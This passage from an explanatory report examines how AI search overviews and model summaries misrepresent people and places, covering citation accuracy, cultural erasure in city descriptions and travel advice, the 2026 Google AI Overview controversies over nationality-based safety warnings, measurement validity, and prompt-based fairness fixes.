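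The checking seems reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts. But the researchers could not include pages from social media and video sites. If such pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims about weather forecasts and school closures were also wrongly flagged, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers collected them. One in nine is therefore closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. The rate was lower for politics (about 6%) and health (about 5%). The study did not examine whether unsupported claims fell more heavily on some groups than on others.

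Its findings on source selection agree with those of *Answer Bubbles*. Sites where users post their own material made up 14% of the overviews' citations but 50% of the links on the first page of results. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on that page. The cited sites had higher credibility ratings than the first page as a whole, but slightly lower ratings than the top three results. Favouring credible sites is a sensible way to avoid false claims, but it also favours people whose views those sites already publish.

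The searches all came from one location in Virginia, using browsers with no history. When the same search produced an overview on two different days, the two overviews cited exactly the same pages in only 0.24% of cases. Giving every distinct query equal weight hardly changed the overall rates, so the averages may be more reliable than any single overview, though they cover only six weeks in one country.

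### What a reader can learn from citations

A citation lets a reader check whether a page supports a claim. But when an answer leaves out a view, there is no claim to check and no link to follow, so the answer can be one-sided even when its citations are excellent.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) put 168 debate questions to several answer engines and "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report. The study counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against the position in the question. GPT-5's deep research mode had the best citations. It cited every source it listed, and only 12.5% of its relevant statements lacked support from its sources. Yet 55% of its answers were one-sided, compared with 63% to 95% for the other deep research tools.

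These rates might be lower in ordinary use, because many of the test questions were worded to favor one side. One question was why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and an answer that gives only reasons why it can't does what the user asked. The researchers also used a language model to classify which side each statement supported, and they report human checks for other parts of the scoring but not for this one. A one-sided answer isn't always wrong either, as the case of the Klan showed. Still, the result shows that an answer can have good citations without giving a fair account of a debate.

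A list of links can make an answer look broader than it is. You.com's deep research mode listed 57 sources on average but cited only about a third of them in the text. An AI Overview may cite a forum but use little of what people wrote there. Several links may also lead back to one press release but look like agreement between independent sources.

Readers also can't tell from a link whether a person wrote the page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions on politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through a detector for AI-generated text, which flagged about 16% of them. A flagged page isn't necessarily wrong, but a model may have written it by condensing other pages, and readers of the final answer can't trace what it left out.

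Someone who suspects that a view is missing has to look outside the answer. A separate search for "farmers flood barrier" might find a page that the system did not select, but it would not find the views of the families in the caravan park if they have never published anything online.

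## How do AI answers portray whole peoples and places?

When someone asks a chatbot about Luanda, the capital of Angola, the answer describes a city of millions, few of whom wrote any of the text the model learned from. Unlike with Amina Yusuf's speech, there is no single source to check the answer against, so researchers usually compare it with answers about other places. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, using two models made by Google, where they worked.

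An AI answer can erase a culture in two ways, a distinction that draws on research on newspapers, film and television. Erasure by omission leaves the culture out entirely, for example in a list of great cities for music that includes none in Africa. Erasure by simplification shows only one dimension of the culture, for example in an account of Luanda that covers nothing but oil.

### Fifty cities

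Qadri and colleagues looked for simplification by having PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, describe 50 cities across the continents. For each city, they collected ten answers to each of five prompts, such as "Can you describe Lagos?", for a total of 2,500 descriptions. In December 2022, paid raters in India marked the themes in each description, including history, geography, culture and the economy. Three people rated each description, and a theme counted if at least two of them marked it.

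The descriptions could differ considerably. One of Santiago focused on the cathedral, the main square and a park with fine views. One of Luanda covered oil, income per head and the price of a house before mentioning an annual festival.

African cities had the lowest culture score of any continent, with raters finding culture in 21.4% of their descriptions, and the highest economy score, at 20.0%. Nine of the ten cities with the lowest culture scores were in Africa or Asia, and eight of the ten with the highest were in the West. African and Asian cities made up nearly half of the list, so about five would be expected in each group of ten by chance. The pattern for the economy was weaker. African and Asian cities took seven of the top ten places, although Africa's score was significantly higher than every other continent's.

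These comparisons are between continents. Within Africa, culture came up slightly more often than the economy, so PaLM did not describe African cities mainly as places of business or poverty. But the figure for culture is worse than it looks, because one of the five prompts asked for "a few paragraphs about the culture" of the city. If PaLM had always complied and the raters had noticed, those answers alone would have brought the figure to 20%. Either the model hardly ever mentioned culture in African cities unless asked, or it often left it out even when asked.

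A count of themes doesn't measure tone or accuracy. The economic theme, for example, covered growth as well as poverty. One description flattered Lagos as Nigeria's commercial nerve centre but wrongly called it "the capital and largest city of Nigeria", though it stopped being the capital in 1991. Qadri and colleagues also concede that the raters may not have known enough about so many places to judge the descriptions well.

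Qadri and colleagues think the gap matters because of its history. Western writers long presented Europe as the home of culture and Africa as a place in need of development, and colonial governments used such accounts to justify their rule. Qadri and colleagues call this a "single story", the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's phrase for one narrative that comes to stand for a whole people.

### Where to go for art

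The test for omission used Google's 2023 model PaLM 2, accessed through a service for developers. The prompts took the form "I like art. Which city should I visit?" and covered seven interests: architecture, art, cultural experiences, history, museums, spiritual journeys and "authentic places". The model answered each prompt ten times in each of four set-ups, such as a general chatbot and an educational tutor, producing 280 recommendations.

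| Region | Answers that named a city there | Most common city (share of mentions) |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 48.9% | Rome (39%) |
| Western Europe | 41.1% | Paris (94%) |
| Eastern Asia | 40.7% | Tokyo (49%) |
| Northern Europe | 27.9% | London (100%) |
| Southern Asia | 8.9% | Varanasi (68%) |
| Southern Africa | 4.3% | Cape Town (100%) |
| Northern Africa | 2.9% | Marrakech (60%) |
| Australia and New Zealand | 2.9% | Sydney (100%) |
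| Western, Eastern and Central Africa | 0% | none |

None of the 280 answers named a city in Western, Eastern or Central Africa. Lack of space can't explain this, since the average answer covered two or three regions. Central Asia, the Caribbean and most of the Pacific were missing too.

Eastern Asia did about as well as Western Europe, while Australia and New Zealand did no better than Northern Africa, so the division was not simply between the West and everyone else. London was the only Northern European city mentioned, which left out Dublin, Edinburgh and Copenhagen. Northern Africa came up in only about eight answers, but those named five different cities.

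The model suggested some regions only for a narrow range of interests. It recommended Southern Asia mostly to people who wanted a spiritual journey, and African cities mainly to people looking for authentic places. It would not have recommended either to a traveller who asked about art.

One AI system may recommend the same few places to millions of people, so a place it ranks slightly below the favourites may never come up. A friend who recommends Paris for its art doesn't erase Dakar in this way. Qadri and colleagues did not measure whether such advice changes where people travel or what they believe. Their results cover one model and one service, both several generations old.

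### The standard behind the comparison

Liu and colleagues complain that this research leaves its standard unclear, and their complaint applies to both tests. Each treats a gap between regions as a sign of erasure, which implies that regions should come out roughly equal. Qadri and colleagues explain why unequal portrayals have done damage in the past, but they don't argue that equality is the right target.

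Equality is hard to define for travel advice. The study divides the world into 22 regions. If each region got the same number of recommendations, Polynesia, with fewer than a million people, would get as many as Southern Asia, with about two billion. Shares based on population would give Southern Asia about a quarter of the recommendations and Polynesia practically none. Shares based on visitor numbers would send people where tourists already go. Qadri and colleagues hint at a population standard when they note that London and Paris each hold less than 10% of their region's people, but a place's population is a poor measure of how many museums it has.

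The objection also applies to the descriptions of cities. Mogadishu has been through decades of war, and describing it with the same mix of themes as Vienna would mislead the reader. Qadri and colleagues themselves write that statistical parity isn't enough, because it matters how a text presents a culture as well as how often. That is a good reason to read the descriptions, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging them.

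The objection has less force for the three African regions that the model never mentioned, where more than a billion people live. Lalibela, an Ethiopian pilgrimage town with medieval churches cut out of solid rock, would suit someone interested in architecture, history or a spiritual journey. Even a standard based on visitor numbers would probably give these regions a few mentions in 280 answers. One can therefore call the omission a fault without knowing the correct share, though judging smaller gaps, such as the one between Northern and Western Europe, does require a standard.

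### White doctors and Black doctors

In the summer of 2026, two disputes about Google's AI Overviews were again about equal treatment, this time of people. In late July, users compared the answer to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" with the answer to the same question about a Black doctor, and found that the two differed in style. Katie Miller, a podcaster and former communications director to the US vice president, called the result "peak woke".

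Google replied on X that the answer seemed to be "picking up particular web pages for this specific search", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). Google added that this did not happen for all queries and that its chatbot, Gemini, did not give the same response.

The explanation is plausible. Articles about patients who want a Black doctor probably tend to discuss trust and past mistreatment, while articles about patients who insist on a white one probably tend to discuss racism towards medical staff. Faithful summaries of the two sets would then differ. Gemini responded differently, which also suggests that the pages mattered, though it may work under different instructions.

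A counterfactual test can't settle whether the answers should match, because people disagree about whether the doctor's race should make a difference. People who apply one rule to everybody will want identical answers, but those who think past discrimination changes what a patient may reasonably ask for will not. Blaming the pages doesn't settle this either, because Google's system selected them and turned them into one answer.

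### "I'm alone with a…"

The August dispute concerned searches phrased as statements. A Reddit user noticed that Google gave advice about emergencies to users who typed that they were alone with a member of certain groups. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, confirmed this for the news site Futurism on 20 August. The overview suggested making tea when the person was a Briton, but when they typed "I'm alone with an African", the overview's advice was to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe.

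Reports differ on when this began. In *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, a Euronews report, Hajdari writes that people had been testing the searches since 23 August, but also dates Google's reply to 20 August. The earlier date fits the Futurism article, and the Italian fact-checking site Facta traces the first posts to the middle of the month. On 23 August, a French comedian, Alicia C'est Tout, posted a video that went viral and brought the story to the French press.

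A woman's video compared AI overviews about an Italian man and an Algerian man. According to Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des*, the overview about the Italian advised her to enjoy his charm but to trust her intuition if she didn't feel safe. The one about the Algerian gave the numbers for the police in its second sentence. Both answers mentioned safety, and the flattering description of the Italian was also a stereotype, but only the answer about the Algerian presented the man as a possible emergency. *Quand les résumés IA de Google reproduisent des biais racistes* (20 Minutes, 2026) also found that the answers changed with nationality.

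Other tests produced exceptions. Bhaskar Mitra, a researcher on search systems, got a warning from Google's AI Overview about a Muslim but not about a Christian or a Hindu (*Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, 2026). When Facta ran tests in Italian on 26 and 27 August, covering about 45 nationalities, the overview warned about Christians and white people but not about Muslims or Black people (Capoccia, *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, 2026).

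| Test | Language | Emergency advice | No emergency advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangermann and Christian, 20 August | English | African, Indian | British |
| Mitra, by 23 August | English | Muslim | Christian, Hindu |
| Alicia C'est Tout, 23 August | French | Algerian | Italian |
| Capoccia, 26–27 August | Italian | Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian, Albanian, Christian, white | Israeli, Indian, Chinese, Muslim, Black |

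According to Hajdari, HuffPost found that the overview answered a search about a Haitian by stating that nationality made no difference. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews that told users to call* (2026) notes that a search about someone from the American city of Virginia Beach still prompted a warning after the answers about nationalities had become neutral.

Google agreed on X that the results "aren't what they should be" and promised improvements. According to the text quoted in Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*, it also said that results varied a lot between searches and that "these inconsistent warnings aren't unique to any one group". The exceptions support this, but inconsistent warnings can still affect some groups more than others. If a third of Facta's 45 nationalities face suspicion in Italy, five warnings assigned at random would all go to that third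 about once in 400 attempts. The French press had also found warnings for Algerians and Arabs and friendly advice for Western Europeans. The results for religion conflict, so they don't show which group fared worse.

By 26 August, HuffPost could no longer reproduce the answers, and the overviews contained only requests for more context or general replies. Facta's warnings date from that day and the next, so the change had not reached every language.

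### Web pages, training and guesswork

Google's explanation in July, that the system was repeating its sources, fits the August searches less well. Few web pages explain what to do when alone with a Norwegian. Google described this kind of gap, which it called a "data void", in *AI Overviews*, its May 2024 account of the feature's mistakes. The overviews had copied satire about eating rocks as if it were advice, because hardly anyone had written seriously on the subject. But in August 2026, Facta got the same message, with the same two emergency numbers, for all five nationalities. Separate pages about Morocco and Albania are unlikely to have produced the same sentence.

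The pages may still have affected which groups set off the message. If a search about an Algerian returned crime reports and a search about an Italian returned dating advice, the system could have treated the first as a question about danger and the second as one about romance. Only Google can check which pages the overviews used. Repeating the searches now wouldn't settle it, because coverage of the scandal has filled what was a gap in the search results. Islam Channel reports that a later overview called being alone with a Muslim "completely normal" and mentioned the controversy.

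The system's guesswork about the user explains more. "I'm alone with an Algerian" isn't a question, so the system has to work out what the person wants. Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag, according to Shopifreaks. That would explain the Virginia Beach result. But every search included the word, even the one about a Briton that produced an answer mentioning tea, so there must be another reason the answers for the Briton and the African differed.

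A small difference in the system's estimate of danger would have been enough to produce such different answers. Suppose it shows emergency numbers whenever it puts the chance that the user is frightened above 2%. If its estimate is 1.9% for an Italian and 2.1% for an Algerian, the search about the Italian brings remarks about charm and the search about the Algerian brings emergency numbers. A low threshold is reasonable because a missed emergency could be fatal, while an unnecessary phone number does the user no harm. But it does harm Algerians, who have no say in it. Even an accurate estimate could do harm. If prejudiced people type the sentence in fear more often when the man is Algerian, the system passes their fear on to everyone else who types it.

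Facta also searched as a man alone with a woman, and got no warnings except when the woman was Albanian. If that difference between men and women seems reasonable, a safety system doesn't have to ignore every trait, and the objection to warnings about nationality needs another basis. Engelmann and Susser's test of equal standing provides a better one. Advice that takes women's fear of violence into account does little to lower men's standing, whereas a warning about Algerians adds to the suspicion they already face.

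The difference in estimated danger may come from training. Saliou's outlet, the French technology site Next, tried similar prompts on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three answered more favourably, to varying degrees, about the Western nationalities tested than about several African ones. All three also presented "gitans", a French word for Roma people, as dangerous, which Saliou attributes to the prevalence of anti-Roma racism. Hajdari adds that the European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency has repeatedly found that Roma face some of the highest rates of discrimination in Europe.

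Three companies' systems are unlikely to share a prejudice by accident, and they probably learned from much of the same text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way that preparing text for training can make it worse. Developers filter the text for quality, and the filters tend to remove what members of a group write about themselves while keeping what outsiders write about them. If a group has few published writers, removing even a little of their work can erase the group's own account. The paper doesn't discuss Roma people, but the description seems to fit them.

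Next's test has limits as evidence about training. Only Gemini responded to the bare statement, so the journalists turned it into a direct question for ChatGPT and Claude, which may have made the user sound more worried. The word "gitan" could also have affected the answers, if hostile texts use it more often than "Rom". StereoTales, a study by the AI testing company Giskard, provides broader evidence. It tested 23 models in ten languages and found harmful associations in every model, according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026).

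The most likely explanation for the August answers is therefore that the word "alone" triggered a safety rule and that associations from training helped determine when the rule applied. The web pages probably mattered more in July. Google could measure how much each factor contributed by running the same searches with retrieval switched off, and then with one fixed set of pages, changing only the nationality. It has not published such a test.

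### Stories about 236 nationalities

Researchers can also look for associations from training by having a model write stories, which it can do without any web pages. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes research by Rettberg and Wigers, who had GPT-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, an average of 50 for each of 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same plot, in which the main character reconnects with a small community after a minor conflict that ends without violence.

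The stories treated nationalities too much alike, whereas Google's overviews in August treated them too differently. The stories would pass a test of equal treatment, even though a reader in Lima or Lagos might recognise nothing of home in them except the names. This is another reason to doubt that equality alone is the right standard for portrayals of a culture.

Stories written by models can also get the details of a culture wrong. In *TALES* (2025), 108 annotators from 71 regions of India, working in 14 languages, marked misrepresentations in 540 stories that models had written about the country. *Which India Survives Translation?* reports that they found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories, and that errors were more common for less prominent regions and for languages with less training text. The models could often answer direct questions about the customs they had misrepresented,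 so most of the errors came from failing to use information they already had.

None of these results can be assumed to hold for search. A model given only a nationality has to invent the people, the place and the plot, but it has little reason to fall back on a stock story when it is summarising a page about a real event. Users also want something different from search, and we can't tell from a cosy village tale about an Algerian whether the same model would offer a police number to a woman who says she is alone with an Algerian. The finding from *TALES* may be the most relevant to search. Retrieval gives a model facts, but the errors about India mostly occurred when the model already had the relevant facts.

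## Do the measurements show real harm?

A count of how often a model recommends Dakar, or drops a refugee's profession, describes only the model's text. To treat the count as evidence of harm, a researcher has to assume that it measures erasure and not something else, such as how complicated the stories were. To claim that the text damages a group's standing, the researcher must also assume that it changes what readers believe, feel or do. Either assumption can be wrong even when the other is right. A sound measure of erasure might include omissions that make no difference to readers, and a summary that does real damage might score well on every common metric.

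### From a broad idea to a number

Erasure is a construct, which means researchers can't observe it directly and must define it before they can measure it. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring constructs such as ideology, democracy and media bias. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that people who evaluate AI systems should borrow the social scientists' method, which separates four levels. The following example shows how it might apply to an invented audit of news summaries.

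| Level | What it contains | In the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Everything people mean by the word | Erasure of refugees |
| Specific definition | What counts, tied to something observable | Summaries omit a refugee's stated profession more often than other people's |
| Instrument | The procedure for measuring it | Two reviewers look for the profession in summaries of 200 pairs of reports that differ only in whether the person is a refugee |
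| Result | The numbers | The profession survives in 60% of summaries about refugees and 85% of the others |

Separating the levels helps people see what they disagree about. A refugee organisation might object to the definition, without needing statistics, because it cares more about whether summaries explain why people fled. A statistician might accept the definition but object that the reviewers could guess which summaries were expected to look worse.

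Wallach and colleagues criticise AI researchers for often going straight from a broad concept to a test without first defining the concept precisely. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, for which paid workers had to interpret a general definition of a stereotype themselves. Some workers may have counted a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype and others not, so it is unclear what a model's score on either test means.

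### What a lower score for one group shows

Many studies of summaries also skip the definition and use a general-purpose score. A common one is word overlap, which compares the model's summary with a reference summary, usually written by a person. The score is the share of words in the reference that also appear in the model's summary. Suppose the reference is "Engineer Amina Yusuf says the flood barrier will fail within five years."

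| Model's summary | Reference words it contains | Keeps her profession |
|---|---|---|
| "Refugee Amina Yusuf says the flood barrier will fail within five years." | 11 of 12 (92%) | No |
| "Amina Yusuf, the engineer who designed the barrier, gives it five more years at most." | 7 of 12 (58%) | Yes |

The summary that erases Yusuf's profession scores much higher. If summaries about refugees scored ten points lower on average than others, erasure could be the cause, but the model might also have reworded those stories more freely. Equal averages would not rule out erasure either, since Longformer's BERTScore barely changed when its summaries lost most of the age terms for adults. The reference summary can also be flawed. If it had described Yusuf as a refugee instead of an engineer, the first summary would have scored 100%.

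Sentiment scores have a different weakness, because a low score for summaries about refugees may mean that the model included the harm they suffered. For example, a model could summarize a report on a fire that killed three refugees as "Three refugees died in a fire after their landlord ignored warnings about the wiring" or as "Residents praised firefighters who brought a blaze under control within an hour." The second summary is more positive but leaves out the deaths.

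These scores are useful in a counterfactual test, where a reliable difference in either one shows that the model responded to the person's group. The difference doesn't show how the model responded, so someone has to read the summaries to find out whether anything is missing.

Wallach and colleagues describe several ways to check whether an instrument measures what its designers intended. One is to compare it with a trusted measure of the same thing. Here, that would mean checking whether overlap falls when reviewers find that a summary has left out a profession. Another is to compare it with measures of different things. Demeaning text is often negative, so a measure of it should correlate somewhat with sentiment, but if the two give nearly identical results, the instrument is probably just detecting negative text.

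Members of the group can also examine the definition. In one of the paper's examples, a team defines demeaning language by patterns such as comparing people to animals, objects or diseases. Disabled people point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational". Another check is what happens when people use the measure. If a company suppresses everything that scores as demeaning, it may also block answers to people who want help writing about their own experiences.

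All this takes time, and Wallach and colleagues admit that nobody can say exactly how much validity is enough. They suggest demanding more when the stakes are higher. That would justify thorough checks for a tool that summarises care records, and perhaps lighter ones for a tool that shortens product reviews. The method also can't determine whether to use the refugee organisation's definition or the auditor's. It only makes the choice visible, so that people without technical training can challenge it.

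### Why published measures go unused

Between June and August 2024, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues asked 12 people who evaluate language-model systems whether they used measures from the research literature instead of designing their own. Nine of the 12 worked for large technology companies or AI start-ups. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports that all 12 had run into problems that stopped them from using public datasets, benchmarks or tools, and that no more than two of them used any one instrument.

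They all complained that the instruments did not fit their systems. One evaluator needed to test situations that arise at work, which general chat benchmarks did not cover. Another had examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Half were uneasy about using any public test, because developers seldom disclose their training data and a model may have learned the answers.

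Even a usable instrument could leave its users unsure how to interpret the score. One user said "you end up with a number" and must then decide when it becomes a problem. Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers publish the scores their instruments give on known datasets, so that users can compare their own results. Several evaluators also gave low priority to harms they saw no clear way to fix. This makes sense for someone with a week to test a product, but a company may then know least about the harms that are hardest to remove.

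Other obstacles had little to do with quality. Some evaluators could not send customers' data to an outside tool or lacked a suitable licence for a dataset. One worked for an organisation that wanted a list of about 30 cases that must never fail, and the evaluator could not see how to get that from a large benchmark. Some said their employers gave them little incentive to measure representational harms compared with other faults. Many built their own tests, and outsiders may be unable to judge what the results mean.

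The study can't show how common these problems are. Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 potential participants they did not know and got one interview, partly because people feared breaking confidentiality agreements. Those who took part were probably more frustrated than most. The interviewers also brought their own list of qualities that a good instrument should have, so it is unsurprising that the answers matched it. Wallach and several colleagues worked on both papers, so the interviews are weak independent support for the method in *Position*. Unexpectedly, the evaluators rarely considered whether an instrument gives similar results when used again, although published research has repeatedly found that many instruments do not.

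### The stop sign and the yield sign

Even a valid measure of a summary does not show how the summary affects its readers. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether an error in a summary can change what people remember of an event they watched themselves.

Participants in the United States saw one of two nearly identical 25-second animated clips of a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other. One or two days later, participants read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one. ChatGPT had written the original text, and the researchers had edited it to plant the error. They told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Everyone then answered 12 two-option questions about the clip.

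Ruslan Khusainov's Russian-language account, *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), gives the results for the 328 people in the main analysis.

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Which sign, after an accurate summary | 83.6% |
| Which sign, after a misleading summary | 44.8% |
| Misled readers who believed an AI wrote it | 46.3% |
| Misled readers who believed a person wrote it | 43.4% |
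| Average for the 11 other questions | 91.4% |

The gap of 39 percentage points is very large, with the odds of a correct answer about six times as high after an accurate summary as after a misleading one. But altered memories don't account for all of it. People who had forgotten the sign would tend to answer correctly after reading the right one and incorrectly after reading the wrong one, without any memory having changed, so part of the gap comes from the accurate summary helping them. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since either way people reported the false sign as something they had seen.

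Telling people that an AI had written the summary made no significant difference, and neither did their trust in AI or how often they used chatbots. Labels may still help somewhat. If the groups were about equal in size, only about 80 misled readers saw each label, and the experiment would have missed a ten-point improvement about three times in four. But it would almost certainly have detected a label that removed most of the effect.

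The timing probably favoured a large effect, because Sim, Eiger and Kohno had participants read the summary and take the test in the same session. The stop and yield signs come from experiments that Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns published in 1978. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) recounts that false information did more damage in those experiments when people received it just before the test than straight after the event.

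They also had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite describe the clips, which produced 20 summaries. Every summary contained at least seven mistakes, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Two short animations are too few to establish a general error rate, and describing video is a different task from condensing text. The memory test also used a false detail, whereas the models' most striking fault was an omission. It therefore provides no evidence on whether people who read a summary that leaves out the collision would forget it, which is the most important question for erasure.

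The experiment was about details of an event, not social groups, but it is relevant to the hope that visiting someone like Rickman's Mrs Smith would correct a misleading summary. If the social worker reads the summary some days after the visit, it may replace part of what the worker remembers seeing. Professionals who keep their own notes would be better protected against this than people who watched a cartoon once.

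### From memory to attitudes

Findings about a road sign are a poor guide to how summaries affect people's views of a group. Hardly anyone cares which sign stood at an imaginary junction, whereas most adults already have opinions about refugees, and one summary may do little to change them. But there is also reason to expect news summaries to have a larger effect, because most readers have no memory of the event to compare with the summary, while the participants had seen the clip.

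Other experiments suggest that readers respond to more than false details. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes one in which people said they would buy a product 83.7% of the time after reading summaries of positive reviews, compared with 52.3% after reading the reviews themselves. The materials resemble those that Alessa and colleagues used to study framing. The difference may be because the summaries left out criticism, or because people preferred a short text to a rambling one. The experiment also measured stated intentions rather than actual purchases.

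Deccan Herald reports that in an earlier experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), people who received misleading AI summaries or chats remembered less of the true information and had less confidence in it. The MIT Media Lab also reports that chatbots that inserted falsehoods into a conversation produced more false memories than written misinformation did. Users who ask follow-up questions may therefore be easier to mislead than those who only read a summary.

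Wording can affect people without stating anything false. In 1974 Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. According to SmarterArticles, people who were asked with the verb "smashed" gave higher estimates than those asked with a milder verb such as "hit", and a week later they were more likely to remember broken glass that was not in the film. Replacing "told the council the barrier would fail" with "voicing concern" in a summary is a similar change in wording, but we can't infer the size of its effect from this experiment.

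The evidence on beliefs about groups comes from studies of related subjects, not of AI summaries. Kay and colleagues found that photographs changed people's estimates of how many women work in an occupation. Moreno-Medina and colleagues found that wording typical of the news changed readers' judgements of a police officer, but they did not ask about the people police shoot.

Researchers at UCLA have designed a project that comes closer. They compare news about Israel and Palestine with models' summaries of it, looking for changes in political lean, framing and facts, and use surveys to find out how those changes affect people's perception of antisemitism and Islamophobia. The university's description of the project includes no results. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because readers could come to see antisemitism or Islamophobia as more widespread without feeling any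 differently about Jews or Muslims.

A direct test would randomly assign people to read either a set of articles or summaries of them, then ask about the groups described, preferably some weeks later. It would need many participants. An experiment with 328 people, split evenly, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take more than 3,000 people. An effect that small could matter if it built up over years of reading summaries, or it could fade within a day, and a single session can't show which. A small study that found no change in attitudes would be weak evidence that summaries are harmless.

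### Wrongs without a demonstrated effect

Some scholars would find harm without such a test. Corvi and colleagues call the entrenchment of a harmful hierarchy a real-world impact, but they define it as happening as soon as the system generates the text, so no experiment on readers could count against their claim. This makes the claim look more like a moral judgement of the text than a prediction about its effects.

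Such a judgement can be sound. Suppose a model's summary of Mrs Smith's care notes called her "a burden on her daughter", but her social worker ignored the phrase and arranged the right help. She would still have a fair complaint against the council that used the model, because it owed her a decent description in its own files. She might also have one against the developer.

One reason to demand evidence of effects is that a company can't fix everything at once, and judgements about wording alone don't show which faults harm people most. Gemma's phrase "wheelchair user", for instance, is respectful but might have led to Mrs Smith receiving less care. Another reason is that claims about effects can be false. A crude stereotype may make readers distrust the system instead of the group, so an auditor who asserts without checking that it spreads prejudice may be wrong.

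Yet if developers waited for a demonstrated effect before correcting anything, they would correct very little, because the experiments would have to be so large. The burden would also fall on people like Mrs Smith, who may never see what a model has written about them.

The argument that a portrayal can be wrong in itself is strongest when a summary insults someone or states a falsehood about them, and weaker for a pattern of omissions. A summary that leaves out one refugee's profession may wrong nobody. If a system does this to refugees slightly more often than to others, most of the objection depends on what readers will come to believe. A council that finds "a burden on her daughter" in a care file should remove it at once. If it finds that summaries omit refugees' professions slightly more often than other people's, it has good reason to make an easy fix, but it would need evidence about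 readers before accepting one that made summaries much less accurate.

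## What reduces misrepresentation, and at what cost?

A council that wants its summaries to keep mentions of refugees' professions can change the instructions it gives the model, choose among several drafts, switch to a model with different training, supply different sources or change what readers see. Changing the instructions is easiest, because it takes effect at once and requires no technical skill.

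### Asking for a fair summary

Zhang and colleagues tried simple changes with GPT-3.5, mostly on the Claritin tweets. When they raised the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, fewer summaries under-represented men or women, but they warn that stray words make such text harder to read. Summaries of three sentences were fairer than summaries of one or five. Single sentences were the least fair, presumably because they have little room for a second view.

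The remaining change added a definition of fairness to the prompt. The share of unfair summaries fell from 51.1% to 47.5% for the Claritin tweets and from 72.7% to 67.0% for tweets about the 2016 US election. For Yelp reviews it hardly changed (21.8% to 21.7%).

In the Claritin summaries, including the definition reduced the average shortfall but made it slightly less equal between men and women. Without the definition, one gender's share of the summaries fell short of its share of the tweets by an average of 7.7 percentage points, and the other's by 7.4. With the definition, the two shortfalls were 8.2 and 6.2, so one gender was more underrepresented than either had been before (these figures are calculated from the published UER and SOF scores).

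Asking for a "fair" summary also affects models differently. In their study of coverage, Li and colleagues asked five models for a summary and then for a fair one. They labelled each source text with its group but did not define "fair". GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B mostly moved further towards covering each group's texts equally, while Gemma 2 27B and Claude 3 Haiku mostly moved further towards proportional coverage. A user who wants one of these standards should therefore specify it.

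### Counting before writing

People often reason better about "4 out of 10 patients" than about "a 40% chance", partly because the first phrase makes clear whom it counts. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, applied this finding from psychology to language models. Their prompt has the model count the opinions before summarising them. For eight comments on the flood barrier, the two kinds of prompt would look roughly like this:

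| Ordinary prompt | REFER version |
|---|---|
| Here are 8 comments on the flood barrier. Write a short text with the most important information. | First work out how many of the 8 comments support the council and how many oppose it. Then write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. Here are 8 comments on the flood barrier. Write a short text with the most important information. |

The researchers tested five models on 900 sets of product reviews and 900 sets of political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly divided between two opinions, and the rest were split three to one in either direction. They also combined the counting instruction with other prompts, such as "Let's think step by step". The table shows the percentage of review summaries that under-represented one side.

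| Model | Ordinary | With counting | Step by step | Step by step with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.6 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.7 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 55.4 | 56.7 | 54.9 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2 | 62.2 | 56.2 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.2 | 59.7 | 58.2 | 55.6 |

Instructing the models to count, with no other change, made four of the five less fair. Combining counting with step-by-step reasoning helped every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, but even in the best result more than half of the summaries were still unfair. In one example, the 8B model did not follow the instruction to count, and its summary began by saying that the product had "mixed reviews". The 70B version's summary began, "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative." This opening is useful because readers can see how common each view is, however much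 space the summary gives it.

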